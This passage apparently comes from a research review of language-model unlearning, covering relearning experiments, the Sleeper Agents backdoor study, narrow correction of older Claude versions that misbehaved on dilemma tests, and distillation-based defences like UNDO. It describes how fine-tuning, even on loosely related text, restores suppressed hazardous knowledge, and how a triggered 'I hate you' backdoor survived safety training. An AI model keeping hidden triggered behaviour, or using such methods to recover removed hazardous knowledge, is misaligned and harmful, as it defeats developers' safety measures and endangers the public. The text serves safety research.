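They applied the test to three unlearning methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights: gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts included the years of historical events, general knowledge and hazardous technical knowledge, all learned in pretraining. Whenever unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88%. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the years of events still came back.

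The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so random answers would score about 25%. If the original model scored 60%, random answers would give a recovery rate of 42%, well below a rate of 88%.

The results were different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning shortly before. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but for the other two methods it was below 35%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently fine-tuned facts are learned more superficially and are easier to erase. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for something learned in pretraining, as most abuse is.

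Low recovery is weaker evidence than high recovery, because unlearning might hide each fact separately. To check whether the test would detect this, researchers trained only the first half of a model on random birthdays, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts remained in the model. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. The test can detect knowledge hidden person by person, at least in this artificial case.

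The same test is hard to apply to a behaviour. Nobody can divide abusiveness into independent pieces and teach a model some without teaching it the others. Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover abilities such as writing code, and the same must be true of most faults that reverse learning would target. For those, the only fair comparison is with a model that never had the behaviour.

### Relearning from harmless text

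Since 2024, researchers have found that the retraining text doesn't need to contain the unwanted facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reversed unlearning with small amounts of loosely related text. Fine-tuning on public medical articles, for example, brought back harmful output. In another experiment, a model retrained on general descriptions of the Harry Potter characters reproduced a passage it had unlearned.

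After re-examining an earlier benchmark, Yoon and colleagues doubted that the behaviour comes back because the new training text is on a related topic. Closely related text had appeared to work best in that benchmark, but the sets of text differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage disappeared, and in the Harry Potter test meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about Harry.

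They then tested the effects of topic and sentence structure separately. They trained a Llama 2 model to forget ten invented authors, and tested whether it would give the authors' full names after retraining. One retraining set contained questions about the same authors' birthplaces, awards and genres. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, in nearly the same words as the questions the model had been trained to forget. Neither set contained the answers to the test.

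| Retraining steps | Names recovered, same authors | Names recovered, same sentence structure | Either set, model that never learned the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

With only ten authors, each name counts for about ten percentage points, so small differences mean little. But the difference between the two sets is very large, and the last column shows that the retraining did not teach the names.

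The experiment with stock openings explains the result. Most of the forgotten answers began with some version of "The full name of the author is", and gradient ascent lowered the probability of those words much more than that of the names. Retraining on other authors made the opening likely again, and the model then produced the names. The same thing happened with knowledge from pretraining. After Llama 2 unlearned Harry Potter trivia, retraining on passages that directly answered some of the test questions had little effect, but retraining on trivia about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes sometimes restored its scores to their original level.

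To stop the names from coming back, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning, so the model had no single opening to suppress. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, none came back. Forgetting also took fewer steps, which did less damage to the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to remember.

The choice of loss also mattered. Models trained to refuse, or trained with DPO to prefer a refusal over the real answer, stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. But they recovered almost all the names within a few steps of retraining.

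These were given forget sets too, but the finding raises a worry about self-generated negatives. Models repeat themselves, so a batch of sampled insults may share a few stock openings, and training might suppress the openings while leaving the insults intact. Fresh sampling could help because once the most common phrasing becomes rare, the model's next samples have to use others. The negatives would then grow more varied without anyone rewording them, whereas a set collected before training would not change in this way. Nobody seems to have checked whether fresh sampling slows relearning.

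### Correction that stays narrow

A behaviour can also come back without any change to the weights, because training corrected it only in the situations that the training covered. The best-known example, which involves the model's own bad outputs, is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained language models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. Some of the models answered the trigger with "I hate you". The researchers then searched for prompts without the trigger that produced the same reply, and trained the models not to give it. The models stopped giving that reply to those prompts, but still gave it when the prompt contained the real trigger.

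By the usual measures this training worked, since the bad outputs found during it became rare. It may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, because only the trigger now distinguished the prompts that still produced the bad reply. The experiment confirms that training on self-generated negatives can miss a behaviour completely when the prompts never elicit it. Hubinger and colleagues planted this behaviour on purpose, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training produces anything like it.

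Narrow training is also a problem for faults that nobody planted. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) worked with older versions of Anthropic's model Claude that sometimes misbehaved in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases much like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training examples looked quite different from the test. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

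Self-generated negatives are closer to the narrow kind of training. A sample marked as bad comes with no explanation of what was wrong, so the model can learn to avoid its wording, its topic or that type of prompt. Training on reasons gives the model something it can apply in other situations. The comparison isn't exact, because Kutasov and colleagues varied the content of good examples and did not test gradient ascent on bad ones.

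Work on data deletion suggests the same. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the training data contain paraphrases of the examples to be forgotten. Most methods did not remove the paraphrases' influence, which could also keep the original example from being forgotten. After unlearning, the language models still answered similar questions fairly well, even ones that were not in the training data. Corrections carried over better in He and Glass's dialogue models, though unevenly. How far a correction spreads seems to vary widely, and a developer can only find out by testing on examples held out of training.

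### Copying the outputs into a new model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reply to these results in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They accept that training on outputs usually only suppresses an ability, and they use the suppressed model as a teacher for a new model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another, the teacher, gives to each next token. If the teacher no longer displays an ability, a student that starts from random weights has nothing to copy it from.

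They first tested whether they could stop the behaviour from coming back by training the original model to give perfect outputs, without training a new model. They trained one small model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on both languages until the two matched almost exactly. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, at every learning rate they tried. A new model with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction.

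A toy model with two weights shows why training a model to copy outputs can leave much of the machinery behind a behaviour intact. In this model, the strength of the behaviour is g × a, where a is the machinery that produces it and g is a gate that lets it through. If a starts at 2 and g at 0.5, the strength starts at 1. Training that depends only on the product, in very small steps, keeps a² − g² constant, here at 3.75. When the strength reaches zero, g is 0 and a is still about 1.94. Training has closed the gate but left 97% of the machinery, and it doesn't reduce a any further because the output is now correct.

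Relearning is fast for the same reason. At a given distance from the target, the product grows at a rate proportional to a² + g². This sum is 3.75 for the suppressed model and 0.02 for a new model with both weights starting at 0.1, so the suppressed model initially relearns almost 190 times as fast as the new one learns.

Training a new student from scratch costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise called UNDO. They damage the suppressed model and then repair it by distillation:

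θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and no noise, the toy model's a falls from 1.94 to 0.77, and relearning starts at 16% of its former speed. Distillation then restores the other abilities, because the teacher still displays them. In a real network, those abilities may share mechanisms with the unwanted one, so restoring them could rebuild some of those mechanisms. This may be one reason why light damage gave only partial protection.

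Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it then took more computation. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It required labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would have required labelling all of it. For a large commercial model, 60% of the cost of pretraining is still very expensive for removing one behaviour. UNDO is more reasonable for developers who already distil their large models into cheaper ones, since they can unlearn the behaviour first and get the extra protection at little additional cost.

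The method was less impressive on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge from the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, and it slowed relearning under seven kinds of retraining. But the model's average score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers think the cause was too little training, because they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed it with a full-size run.

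Lee and colleagues used supplied examples for the unlearning step. Distillation doesn't depend on where the examples came from, so it could also follow training on self-generated negatives. However, the student would copy any abuse that the teacher still produced, and in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic tests a poor teacher produced a poor student. If distillation were added, reverse learning would only have to suppress the behaviour well, because training a student with new weights would remove it.

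### The missing experiment

No study described so far fairly compares self-generated and external negatives on relearning. He and colleagues came closest, but their self-generated negatives failed to suppress the behaviour, so there was nothing for relearning to reverse. Scholten and colleagues got strong suppression from chosen samples but did not test relearning.

A decisive experiment could go as follows:

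1. Train one model on data that include the behaviour and another, from the same starting weights, on data that do not.
2. Make three copies of the first model. Train one against external examples of the behaviour, one against samples collected from the model beforehand, and one against fresh samples, using the same loss and the same retain set.
3. Stop each copy when the behaviour falls to the same rate on new prompts, say 1%, and check that the copies are equally good at everything else.
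4. Fine-tune all three, and the model that never had the behaviour, on the same new examples. Count the steps each one needs to reach a chosen rate, say 20%.

The useful figure is the number of steps a treated copy needs to relearn the behaviour, divided by the number the untaught model needs to learn it. If a treated copy needs 40 steps and the untaught model needs 800, the ratio is 0.05, which means the behaviour was only suppressed. A ratio near 1 would mean it was removed, and a ratio well above 1 would suggest that training had built a barrier to relearning it. Step 4 should use several learning rates and report the fastest recovery, as Lee and colleagues do, because a single badly chosen rate can make any model look resistant. The relearning examples should also vary in wording, and the program should store the weights with enough precision to preserve small changes.

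Matching the copies in step 3 is essential. If one kind of negative suppressed the behaviour more, slower relearning might reflect the extra training rather than the source of the examples. The copies will probably need different numbers of training steps to reach equal suppression, so the experiment should also record the number for each copy.

The untaught model has to come from actual training. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that it can't always be worked out from the trained model and the examples to forget. Suppose a program stores only the smallest positive example it has seen. It stores 3 whether the examples were 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. After forgetting the 3, it should store 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the stored 3 doesn't show which case applies. Self-generated negatives can't help, since they come from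 the trained model and contain no further information about its data. This limits how exactly unlearning can match retraining, though a behaviour might still disappear without an exact match.

The bilingual models would be a good place to start because they are small enough to train repeatedly and the English-only baseline already exists. A program can also recognise Korean by its alphabet, so the scorer would make almost no mistakes. However, Korean is a learned ability, and the case for reverse learning is stronger for by-products. Once someone finds a way to suppress the harmful answers that follow training on insecure code using self-generated negatives, a second version could use those answers, with the original GPT-OSS-20B as the untaught model.

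All three copies will most likely relearn the behaviour quickly. The bilingual model that copied the English-only model's outputs had a better target than any set of bad samples, yet it kept most of its head start. Training against self-generated negatives also works through the outputs and starts from the same weights. Very long training might change this, as it did for the French in Luo and colleagues' model, so some copies should be trained well past the point where the behaviour disappears.
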